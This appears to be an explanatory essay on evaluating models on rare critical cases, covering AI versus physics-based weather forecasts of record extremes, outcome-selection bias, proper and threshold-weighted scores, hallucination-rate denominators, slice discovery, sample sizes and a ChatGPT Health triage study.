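*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES calculates the weather from physical equations. The AI models learn patterns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

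The team divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, also the training period of nearly all the AI models. Any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. With two readings a day, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up only about 0.09% of all cases, so they had little influence on a model's overall error.

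Zhang and colleagues measured that error as the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes), and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all lead times. But on heat, cold and wind records alone, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, with the largest gaps at short ones. The pattern was the same in 2018, for which Fuxi forecasts were not available.

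The AI models also forecast too few records, and their temperature forecasts for record-hot days were generally too low. These underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the old record, as if the models had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in their training data. HRES had this problem much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data, and that weather services should keep running physics-based models alongside them.

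This looks like a clear ranking reversal on safety-critical cases, with a large sample and two test years. However, the team chose the cases by their outcomes, which weakens the evidence.

### If only disasters count, always predicting disaster wins

Suppose a town has dangerous weather on 100 of 1,000 days, and its river floods on ten of those 100. No one can tell in advance which ten. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood on each dangerous day and 0% on the rest, while an alarmist gives 100% every day. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

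| Average Brier score | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 flood days | 0.81 | 0 |
| All 1,000 days | 0.009 | 0.99 |

An alarmist who always predicts a flood gets a perfect score on the floods but a terrible score overall. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. If the public judges forecasters only after a catastrophe, they have to choose between giving honest forecasts that make them look incompetent and exaggerating the risk to look wise.

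Lerch and colleagues also simulated the problem with numerical forecasts. Their "perfect" forecaster knew the expected outcome each time, and their "extremist" added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

Recall has the same flaw, because it counts only real events. The alarmist's recall is 100%, and no number of false alarms can lower it. Comparing recall is informative only alongside the false-positive rate. Kale and Bajwa's comparison of models on collapsed lungs avoids this problem because they also measured false alarms.

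Selecting cases by their outcome can mislead even when nobody exaggerates. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales as an example. A store's best-selling items on a given day include many that sold unusually well by chance, so even a well-calibrated forecast will have been too low for them on average. Every item that sold nothing was over-forecast, because every forecast was above zero.

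This effect can grow with the outcome. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast is on average one third of the outcome that follows, so the average shortfall is 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and 2 when the outcome is 3. A shortfall that grows with the record margin therefore does not by itself show that an AI model has an upper limit. But temperatures a few days ahead are much more predictable than the outcomes in this simulation, so the effect on weather forecasts should be smaller.

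Zhang and colleagues discussed the dilemma and tried to rule it out. They raised and lowered all the forecasts by varying amounts to see how precision changed with recall, and HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. They also repeated the error comparison on cases chosen by forecast, where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES again had the lower error.

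The second check is good evidence that GraphCast fell short on those cases. A forecast of the mean that used all the available information would have the lowest expected squared error on any set of cases chosen in advance. But the check leaves out every record that either model failed to predict, which makes the set of cases much smaller.

Choosing cases by forecast can also encourage gaming. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a weather agency that plans to compare two rainfall systems only when at least one forecasts 20 millimetres or more. The team behind one system can then raise a forecast to 20 millimetres to include a case where it expects to beat its rival. Nobody designed GraphCast or HRES around the check by Zhang and colleagues, so gaming is unlikely to explain their result, but it could matter in a competition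 with published rules.

### A forecast of the mean against a single simulated outcome

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the original comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. AI models that give a single number are usually trained to minimise squared or absolute error, so they predict something close to the mean or median of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome.

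Suppose the record in some place is 40°C. On each of 100 days, the expected temperature is 38°C, with a 30% chance of passing 40°C. The temperature should therefore pass the record on about 30 of the days. The table compares forecasting the mean with forecasting a single outcome drawn at random from the same probabilities.

| | Records forecast | Records caught (of 30) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
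| Forecast of the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single simulated outcome | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The simulated outcome predicts some of the records and the mean predicts none, although both are based on the same knowledge of the weather. Over all 100 days, the simulated outcome would have twice the mean squared error.

This explains why AI models forecast too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES was closer to the records that occurred. A simulated outcome that differs from the mean only by chance would be no closer to those records on average. Wessel and colleagues compared HRES with a physics-based *ensemble*, a set of runs that start from slightly different conditions. HRES was warmer than the ensemble average on more than 80% of heat records, while chance alone would give about half. HRES probably also ran warmer in those places or captured local detail that the ensemble missed.

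### Scores that keep every case

A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their best average score when the probabilities they state are the ones they believe. The Brier score is proper when it covers all cases, but not when the cases are chosen by outcome.

For a quantity such as temperature, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results. If *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and *y* is the temperature that occurs, then

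CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The *threshold-weighted* version multiplies the squared difference by a weight *w*(*z*), which might be 1 above 40°C and 0 below it. The score then depends only on what a forecast says about temperatures above 40°C, but it still includes every day.

In a simplified version with three thresholds, an honest forecaster gives a 30% chance of passing 40°C, 10% of passing 41°C and 2% of passing 42°C. An alarmist gives 100% for all three.

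| Temperature reached | Honest forecaster's score | Alarmist's score |
|---|---|---|
| 41.5°C | 0.7² + 0.9² + 0.02² = 1.30 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
| 38°C | 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.02² = 0.10 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.00 |

The alarmist does better on the hot day but much worse on the ordinary one. If the honest probabilities are correct, the honest forecaster averages 0.32 in the long run and the alarmist averages 2.58.

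In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster got 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 on a threshold-weighted score focused on the top 5% of outcomes. But a forecaster who ignored current conditions and stated the same long-run probabilities every time got 0.019. They also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting differences between forecasts.

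Holzmann and Klar (2017) reply in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that those simulations did not test the situation where weighted scores are most useful. A weighted score can favour a forecast that is better in the region that matters and worse elsewhere, even when an ordinary score would not. A ranking reversal is one such situation.

Taggart extended threshold weighting to forecasts that give a single number by splitting the squared error into a part below a threshold and a part above it. The table shows the split for a threshold of 40°C.

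| Forecast | Outcome | Ordinary squared error | Part above 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37°C | 39°C | 4 | 0 |
| 41°C | 43°C | 4 | 4 |
| 38°C | 42°C | 16 | 4 |
| 42°C | 38°C | 16 | 12 |

The score penalizes the false alarm in the last row three times as much as the equally large miss above it, so forecasters still do best by honestly reporting the mean they expect. In an artificial example, Taggart compared two systems with nearly equal overall error. The upper part of the score showed that one was significantly better at high values, and the lower part showed that the other was significantly better at low values. A tester can therefore find a real reversal without discarding any cases.

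### How the weather rankings change

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied a threshold-weighted score to 2020 forecasts from HRES and the same three AI models. They first converted each single-number forecast into probabilities, based on the outcomes that followed lower and higher forecasts from the same model. If 40°C often follows a forecast of 38°C, the converted forecast reflects that. The conversion method comes from *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), which found GraphCast better than HRES overall. In the 2026 study, GraphCast also beat HRES on record-breaking events for every variable and lead time tested, including heat, cold and wind.

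This result measures how much information the forecasts contain, which may be more than a user could extract in practice. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same data they used for scoring. If they had fitted it only to the weather archive that defines the records, it would have given every record a probability of zero, and all the models would have tied. They also used a coarse grid of 1.5 degrees, about 165 kilometres at the equator, which may have removed local detail from the forecasts.

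*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) is a follow-up that compares HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora, in 2022. All four models started from the same data, and the researchers checked them against the same data too. The ranking on records depended on the score:

| Score | Result on heat, cold and wind records |
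|---|---|
| Squared error on observed records only | HRES generally best at all lead times |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after conversion to probabilities | HRES best at short lead times, with no consistent lead later |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Aurora generally best, and HRES worst at longer lead times |

HRES forecast records more often than the AI models did. Its threshold-weighted errors were mostly false alarms, while theirs were mostly misses. The first score ignores false alarms on days without a record, which helps HRES. The third may be unfair to HRES, because Biegert and colleagues argue that it favours AI models trained to forecast the mean. The second score is therefore the fairest of the three, and neither HRES nor the AI models did clearly better on it.

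Wessel and colleagues avoided the conversion by testing AI models that produce ensembles directly. They compared two such models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction, since weather services usually apply one.

| | WeatherNext2 | WeatherGen | Corrected physics-based ensemble | Physics-based ensemble |
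|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 72 hours ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | Baseline |
| Records above every ensemble member, 12 to 120 hours ahead | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |
| Records observed for each record forecast, 72 hours ahead | 0.97 | About 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

The Brier scores are the strongest evidence here, because they cover every case. The second row counts only observed records, so it has the same weakness as recall. The corrected ensemble does about as well as WeatherNext2 on that row, but it forecasts 39% more records than occur. WeatherNext2 also has more chances to include an extreme value, because it has 64 ensemble members and the physics-based ensemble has 50.

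The choice of reference data makes a large difference. Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. That estimate gave 795,818 heat records for 2022, compared with 622,799 in ERA5, and only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, though the AI models still led at 84 hours.

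Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both references draw on their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. These results support the AI model's lead on record heat but suggest that the 24% figure is too high for local forecasts.

The same problem affects the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own estimate. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that on heat and cold records selected from ERA5, every AI model beat HRES with ERA5 as the reference but lost to it with HRES's estimate as the reference. Zhang and colleagues also scored all the models against HRES's estimate, and HRES still won, but that reference favoured HRES. On wind records, HRES had the lowest error under every combination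 of references.

For record heat, the evidence now favours AI models that produce probabilities. HRES's lead on record wind depends less on the choice of reference, but *Beyond the record* compares models only on observed records. No one has yet run a test like that of Wessel and colleagues for wind or cold. Their main results also come from a single year, and the European Centre has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. In an additional test on 2020, an older AI model beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against HRES's own estimate.

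The original finding still matters to anyone who takes a single-number AI forecast literally. A service that warns only when such a forecast exceeds the record will issue too few warnings. It could lower the trigger or, better, use probabilities.

### When a model's own errors define the slice

A slice can also mislead if it contains different cases for each model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports a "hallucination rate". This is how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. The number of questions in the denominator therefore depends on how much the model knows.

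| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Declined | 8 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 12/20 = 60% | 24/60 = 40% |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate, but on the same questions it gives twice as many wrong answers as Model A and fewer correct ones.

B may not be more cautious than A on the same questions. Suppose B also fails to answer correctly the 20 questions that A gets wrong or declines. If B guesses on 16 of those and on eight of the other 40 questions it fails, its overall rate is still 40%, but on the 20 shared questions it guesses 80% of the time and A only 60%. B's overall rate is lower than A's because it includes many easier questions that B declines.

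Rates for current models vary widely. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). A month earlier, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

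The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it does not answer correctly. If Opus 5.5 answered half the questions correctly, it would be wrong on 25% of them, and Astra would be wrong less often if it answered more than about 58% correctly. Astra's higher hallucination rate (59%, against 50% for Opus 5.5) therefore doesn't establish that it gives more wrong answers. The gap with Argon is much harder to reverse, because Argon can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions and Astra would have to answer more than 93% correctly to get below that.

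The hallucination rate does show how often a model admits ignorance when it lacks the answer. But a buyer who needs to know how many false statements to expect should look at the share of all questions answered wrongly, along with the share answered correctly.

Tests built from one model's failures have a similar bias. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On A's 100 errors, A scores zero and B scores about 90%. On B's errors, the scores are reversed, even though the models are equally good. OpenAI's tests on conversations that earlier models handled badly would tend to make a newer model look better, so this bias cannot explain the cases where the newer model scored lower. Subset searches such as OODSelect need held-out models or data because of the same bias.

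### When unequal results do not mean a faulty model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a model that makes the best possible use of the available information generally performs unequally across groups of people when the groups differ.

Suppose some patients have clear symptoms and others have ambiguous ones. An ideal model diagnoses 95% of the clear cases correctly and 60% of the ambiguous ones, whatever the patient's age. If 80% of younger patients have clear symptoms, its accuracy for them is 88%. If 30% of older patients have clear symptoms, its accuracy for them is 70.5%. An auditor who saw only those two accuracy figures might suspect that the model had learned too little about older people.

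Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second calculation alongside the usual breakdown by group. The auditor weights the whole population so that its mix of symptoms matches that of older patients, then compares the weighted accuracy with the model's accuracy for older patients. Here both are 70.5%, so the difference in symptoms accounts for the entire gap.

A zero difference does not prove the model is good. Suppose a better model could diagnose 80% of the ambiguous cases, raising accuracy by 14 points for older patients but only four for younger ones. The second calculation would still give a difference of zero for the weaker model, because that model does equally badly on ambiguous cases at every age. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a poor model from an unavoidable difference in difficulty.

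The adjustment also fails to remove the gap if the same symptoms carry different risks in different groups. In US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding each person's group to the insurance model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

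Biased records are harder to deal with. If doctors often miss a disease in one group, the records will list many of its sick members as healthy. A model trained and tested on those records may appear accurate for that group while repeating the doctors' mistakes. Neither the usual breakdown nor the weighted comparison can detect this without outside knowledge of how the records went wrong.

Testing two models on the same slice gives both the same cases, so if one correctly diagnoses 70.5% of older patients and the other 84.5%, harder cases cannot explain the gap. But the choice of metric can still affect which model looks better. In simulations where group membership was informative, Pfohl and colleagues found that giving it to a model generally improved net benefit and log loss, a proper score that heavily penalises confident errors. But when recall rose, the share of negatives classified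 correctly often fell, and vice versa. A model that is better for a group can therefore have lower recall in it. A reversal in a proper score, calculated over every case in a slice that the testers defined in advance, is stronger evidence than a reversal in recall alone.

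## How are critical slices found, and how many cases do they need?

To define a slice in advance, testers need some idea of where a model might fail dangerously. They can start from known hazards, search recorded facts about the cases, or use software that groups similar errors. They then need enough cases in the slice to tell a real weakness from chance, and published results often use far too few.

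### Starting from known dangers

In a *hazard analysis*, testers list the harms a system could cause and work out what kinds of case could lead to each. For example, a telephone triage program could tell a caller having a heart attack to wait. That suggests testing the program on callers who describe the pain vaguely, callers whose pain is in the jaw or stomach, and callers who speak through an interpreter. The description of each group should be precise enough for someone to sort cases by it without seeing any model's answers.

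Incident records add failures that nobody predicted. Waymo's recall, for example, gave anyone testing a driving system a reason to test it around stopped school buses. But these records cover only failures that someone noticed, and they rarely count the similar cases that went well. Testers can therefore use them to choose what to test, but not to estimate how often a model fails.

Both methods lead testers to cases where errors do serious harm. Automated searches target high error rates instead, so they may return a weakness that matters little, such as the limb X-ray model's poor performance on degenerative joint disease.

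### Searching recorded attributes

If each case has recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the type of scanner, software can check combinations of them. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) presents Slice Finder, which compares a model's errors inside each slice with its errors on the remaining cases, tests whether the difference is significant, and limits false discoveries. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) calculates a subgroup's *divergence*, the gap between its result and the whole dataset's. The tool DivExplorer takes the same approach.

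The result can be any quantity that has a value for each case, such as whether the model missed a real event. A tester with two models could search for ranking reversals by using the difference between their errors. Unlike OODSelect, the search would also describe the cases it found.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce 9,920 slices that use up to three of them. Most contain few cases, so these tools usually set a minimum size, which can exclude the slices that matter most. In one example, *Identifying Biased Subgroups* used a minimum of 0.5% of the records, which would rule out any slice that makes up one case in a thousand.

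Analysts can also steer the search themselves. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents a tool that lets them re-rank subgroups by error rate or coverage and try other definitions. This makes the data easier to explore, but every new ranking is another chance to pick out an accidental pattern.

An attribute search can find only slices defined by recorded attributes. ChestX-ray14 has no labels for chest drains, so no search of its attributes could have shown that the model missed collapsed lungs in patients without drains.

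### Grouping similar errors

For images and other data without useful attributes, researchers turn to *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each case, with similar cases getting similar numbers. Software can then look for clusters of cases where the model makes many errors. Some methods use embeddings from inside the model under test. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used a separate model that places images and text in the same space. Their method has three steps:

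1. The separate model produces an embedding for each case.
2. A clustering algorithm groups cases that have similar embeddings, similar correct answers and similar predictions from the model under test.
3. The software finds the phrase whose embedding best matches each group, and uses it as a description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they already knew of a weak slice. Earlier methods found at most 23% of the slices. Domino found 36%, so a team that relied on it alone would still have missed almost two thirds.

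*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) introduced a method that beat Domino on a public collection of 886 such settings, but real audits have no list of correct answers. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods. It also found that fixing one error slice improved results on overlapping slices, so a list of ten slices may describe fewer than ten faults.

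*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of Domino on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Across the 15 groups it found, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and recall from 10% to 98%. Across groups based on recorded attributes, accuracy ranged from 80% to 95% and recall from 39% to 60%.

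Some of that wider range comes from the method, which uses the model's predictions to form the groups. The worst group consists mainly of X-rays that the model flags, so recall there is 98%, but the model correctly clears only 2% of the healthy hearts. Accuracy in such a group is close to precision, so the 61% mostly measures how often the model's alarms are right. A hospital could not use this group to compare two models, because a second model would flag different X-rays.

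Another, more useful group contained an unusually large share of men with a high body mass index, and the model caught only 10% of their enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist. Several other groups had no clear explanation, even though the dataset has unusually rich records. Embeddings from a medical image model produced four groups linked to lung disease, while those from a general image model produced none.

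*Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly argues that the groups these methods find may be real but make little clinical sense. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn that a readable description from a separate language model may not reflect why the tested model failed. In a user study, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people often explained the same slice differently. Even when a description fitted most of a slice's images, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images matching that description.

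### Why a slice found by search needs fresh data

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of case, and a tester checks 100 slices of 20 cases each. Slices have two errors on average, but there is a 68% chance that at least one has six or more. If that happens, the tester would report a slice with 70% accuracy or less, even though the model would be right on 90% of new cases of the same kind.

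Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, saw a similar drop when they tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions about long documents. They checked whether 34 properties of the questions were associated with more or fewer errors. In the first part of the data, 20 properties showed a difference of at least 10 percentage points. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffled each property's yes-or-no labels among the questions. Only one of the 20 differences, at 36 points, stood out from the shuffled results, and it shrank to 5 points on the questions they had held back.

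Real patterns also tend to look smaller in held-back data, because a search is more likely to pick out patterns that chance has exaggerated. In a second test, the model had to find a code by looking through linked tables. In the first part of the data, the error rate was 67 percentage points higher on questions that needed three lookups than on questions that needed one. The gap was 48 points in the held-back part, so the pattern was real but the first estimate was probably too high.

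Testers should therefore set some cases aside before they search, or afterwards collect new cases that fit the slice's description. New cases are usually better for a rare slice, because splitting 40 emergencies leaves too few in each half. Failing to confirm a difference on a slice also does not show that there is none. In simulations based on their own sample sizes, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time.

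### How many cases are enough?

A perfect result on a small slice is weak evidence. If a model's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A model with a failure rate as high as about 3/*n* still has a 5% chance of a perfect result.

| Cases tested, with no failures | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
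| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Comparing two models takes more cases, because both results are uncertain. Suppose model A's true recall is 80% and model B's is 90%. A buyer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% risk of a false finding if the models are equal. With a separate set of emergencies for each model, each set needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² = 196 cases.

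The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. If emergencies are 1% of calls, a random sample must contain about 20,000 calls per model to include about 200 emergencies. Detecting a smaller difference, 80% against 85%, would require about 900 emergencies per model, or 90,000 calls.

### Testing both models on the same cases

The buyer can test both models on the same emergencies, which at least halves the total. It usually saves more than that, because models tend to find the same cases hard. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula. The middle bracket above becomes

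0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 2*r* × √(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results. With a correlation of 0.5, the buyer needs about 102 emergencies in total instead of 392.

Only the cases where the models disagree help to separate them. Suppose A catches 80 of 100 emergencies and B catches 90. The strength of the evidence depends on how far their misses overlap:

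| Caught only by A | Caught only by B | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 15 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 18 | 7.6% |

A published recall for each model is therefore not enough to judge the difference. The buyer needs the results case by case.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that a paired test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the usual 5% level, even if they all go in the same direction. On 60 tasks, that is a gap of at least 10 points. A test of that size would detect a true improvement on 5% of tasks only about 8% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks. On the nine subtle hip fractures in the Adelaide study, one reader would have to catch at least six that another missed, even if the first missed none that the other caught.

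Kotawala also found that many gaps on large public leaderboards are too small for the tests to detect reliably. A gap counts as resolved if a test of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap that large. By this standard, 11 of 40 comparisons on the first Open LLM Leaderboard were unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved, and this rose to six when Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject giving similar results.

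Models separated by an unresolved gap may still differ. Some unresolved gaps are even statistically significant, because the standard requires a gap of 2.8 times its standard error, while significance requires only 1.96. If 12,032 questions cannot separate neighbouring models, a slice of them is much less likely to. The smallest detectable gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a slice with 1% of the questions can detect only gaps at least ten times as large as the full set can.

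Buyers who calculate their own sample sizes should also check what their software assumes. In Kotawala's example, comparing 65% with 60% accuracy requires 1,028 shared questions. With three of five common formulas and tools, a user who takes the sample size for one model and makes the standard adjustment for correlation gets 515.

### Checking many slices at once

If two models are equally good on each of 20 independent slices, and a tester compares them on every slice at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 slices, detecting the difference between 80% and 90% recall then requires about 370 emergencies per model in each slice instead of 196.

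The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. Repantis and colleagues compared it with their shuffling method on simulated audits that contained no real patterns. Even after checking held-back cases, the shuffling method confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the audits modelled on the long-document test, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. A team therefore has little reason to avoid Benjamini–Hochberg.

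Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false findings but makes real dangers easier to miss. A team can limit this risk by naming a few safety-critical slices before the test and correcting only for those. It can then treat findings in the other slices as leads to check on new data.

Reporting only the worst result has a similar problem, because the class or slice with the fewest cases often comes out worst by chance. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors. The models rated each answer on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. Only two answers were strong refusals, so a model's accuracy on that class had to be 0%, 50% or 100%.

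Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first by worst-class accuracy alone, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first by overall accuracy. Claude led overall by 5.5 to 7.5 points, but even that ranking was uncertain because no pair of models differed significantly after a correction for six comparisons. Before ranking the models, Chang and colleagues decided that no metric should depend on a class with fewer than 50 cases. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, worst-class accuracy was the best rule for choosing between versions of a model, but a team can use it safely only if every class is large enough.

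*Partial pooling* makes estimates for small slices less erratic by moving each one towards the average of similar slices. Suppose recall averages 85% across a hospital's emergency categories, and that average is given the weight of 20 cases, based on how much recall varies between categories. In one category, the model caught two of five emergencies. The pooled estimate is (2 + 0.85 × 20)/(5 + 20) = 76%, not 40%. In another, it caught 40 of 100, and the estimate is (40 + 17)/(100 + 20) = 47.5%. The second estimate stays closer to the observed 40% because it is based on more cases.

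The weight of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about eight points in true recall between categories. If recall varies more than that, the average should get less weight. Partial pooling can also hide a real danger if the small category is unlike the others, because it makes a very poor result look ordinary. A hospital should pool only categories that it expects to behave alike, and report the raw count next to the estimate.

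### Adding more of the rare cases

Testers can get 200 emergencies without collecting 20,000 random calls by using *enriched sampling*, which deliberately includes more rare cases than ordinary use does. Recall and the false-positive rate stay valid if the chosen cases are typical of their kind, but testers have to reweight accuracy and precision.

In the first example, model A is right on 50% of emergencies and 98% of routine calls, and model B on 90% and 96%. If we test both on 200 emergencies and 800 routine calls, emergencies are 20% of the test but 1% of real calls. Each emergency should therefore count as 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 of a case, and each routine call as 0.99/0.80 = 1.24 cases.

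| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unweighted | 88.4% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy, reweighted | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Precision, unweighted | 86% | 85% |
| Precision, reweighted | 20% | 19% |

Without the weights, B leads on accuracy and at least 80% of each model's alarms appear to be correct. Applying the weights puts A ahead again, and about 80% of alarms are then false.

Finding the rare cases is harder than weighting them. Suppose a hospital uses a keyword filter to pick 1,000 of 100,000 calls, reviews all 1,000 and finds 600 emergencies. It also reviews a random 2,000 of the other 99,000 calls and finds four. Each of those four represents 49.5 calls, so the filter probably missed about 198 emergencies. If a model catches 570 of the 600 but only one of the four, its unweighted recall is 95%, but its reweighted recall is (570 + 49.5)/(600 + 198) = 78%.

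The second figure is the fairer estimate, but it depends heavily on four calls, so the hospital would need to review many more of the calls that the filter passed over. Leaving those calls out would hide the emergencies that callers describe in unusual words, which a model is also likely to miss, and the uncertainty would remain.

### Two emergencies asked 64 times

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' medical questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The result that drew most attention was that it *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, meaning its advice was not urgent enough. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), described this as more than half of the cases that needed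 emergency care.

The study team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without objective data such as laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, adding a remark that played down the symptoms, or adding an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

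Half of the scenarios had a single correct answer, and that answer was the emergency department in only two of them. The team later tested four textbook emergencies as well, at a reviewer's suggestion.

| Scenario | Replies | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes | 32 | 5 |
| Both scenarios in the main analysis | 64 | 33 (52%) |
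| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |
| All six scenarios | 192 | 33 (17%) |

Both 52% and 17% depend on which scenarios the team happened to write, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health under-triages real emergencies. A third asthma-like scenario would have raised the rate, and a heart attack scenario might have lowered it.

As with NOHARM's variations of each case, the 64 replies also carry much less information than 64 separate emergencies would. If each scenario has *m* variants and the correlation between replies to the same scenario is *r*, the *effective sample size* of *n* replies is

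*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

The correlation between replies to the same scenario is about 0.67, so the 64 replies carry about as much information as 64/(1 + 31 × 0.67), or three, independent cases. Treating the versions with and without objective data as separate scenarios raises this to about six. The 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate is 40% to 63% if the repetition is ignored, but roughly 13% to 88% with three independent cases. If the 64 replies had covered 64 different emergencies, they would have estimated the rate to within about 12 percentage points.

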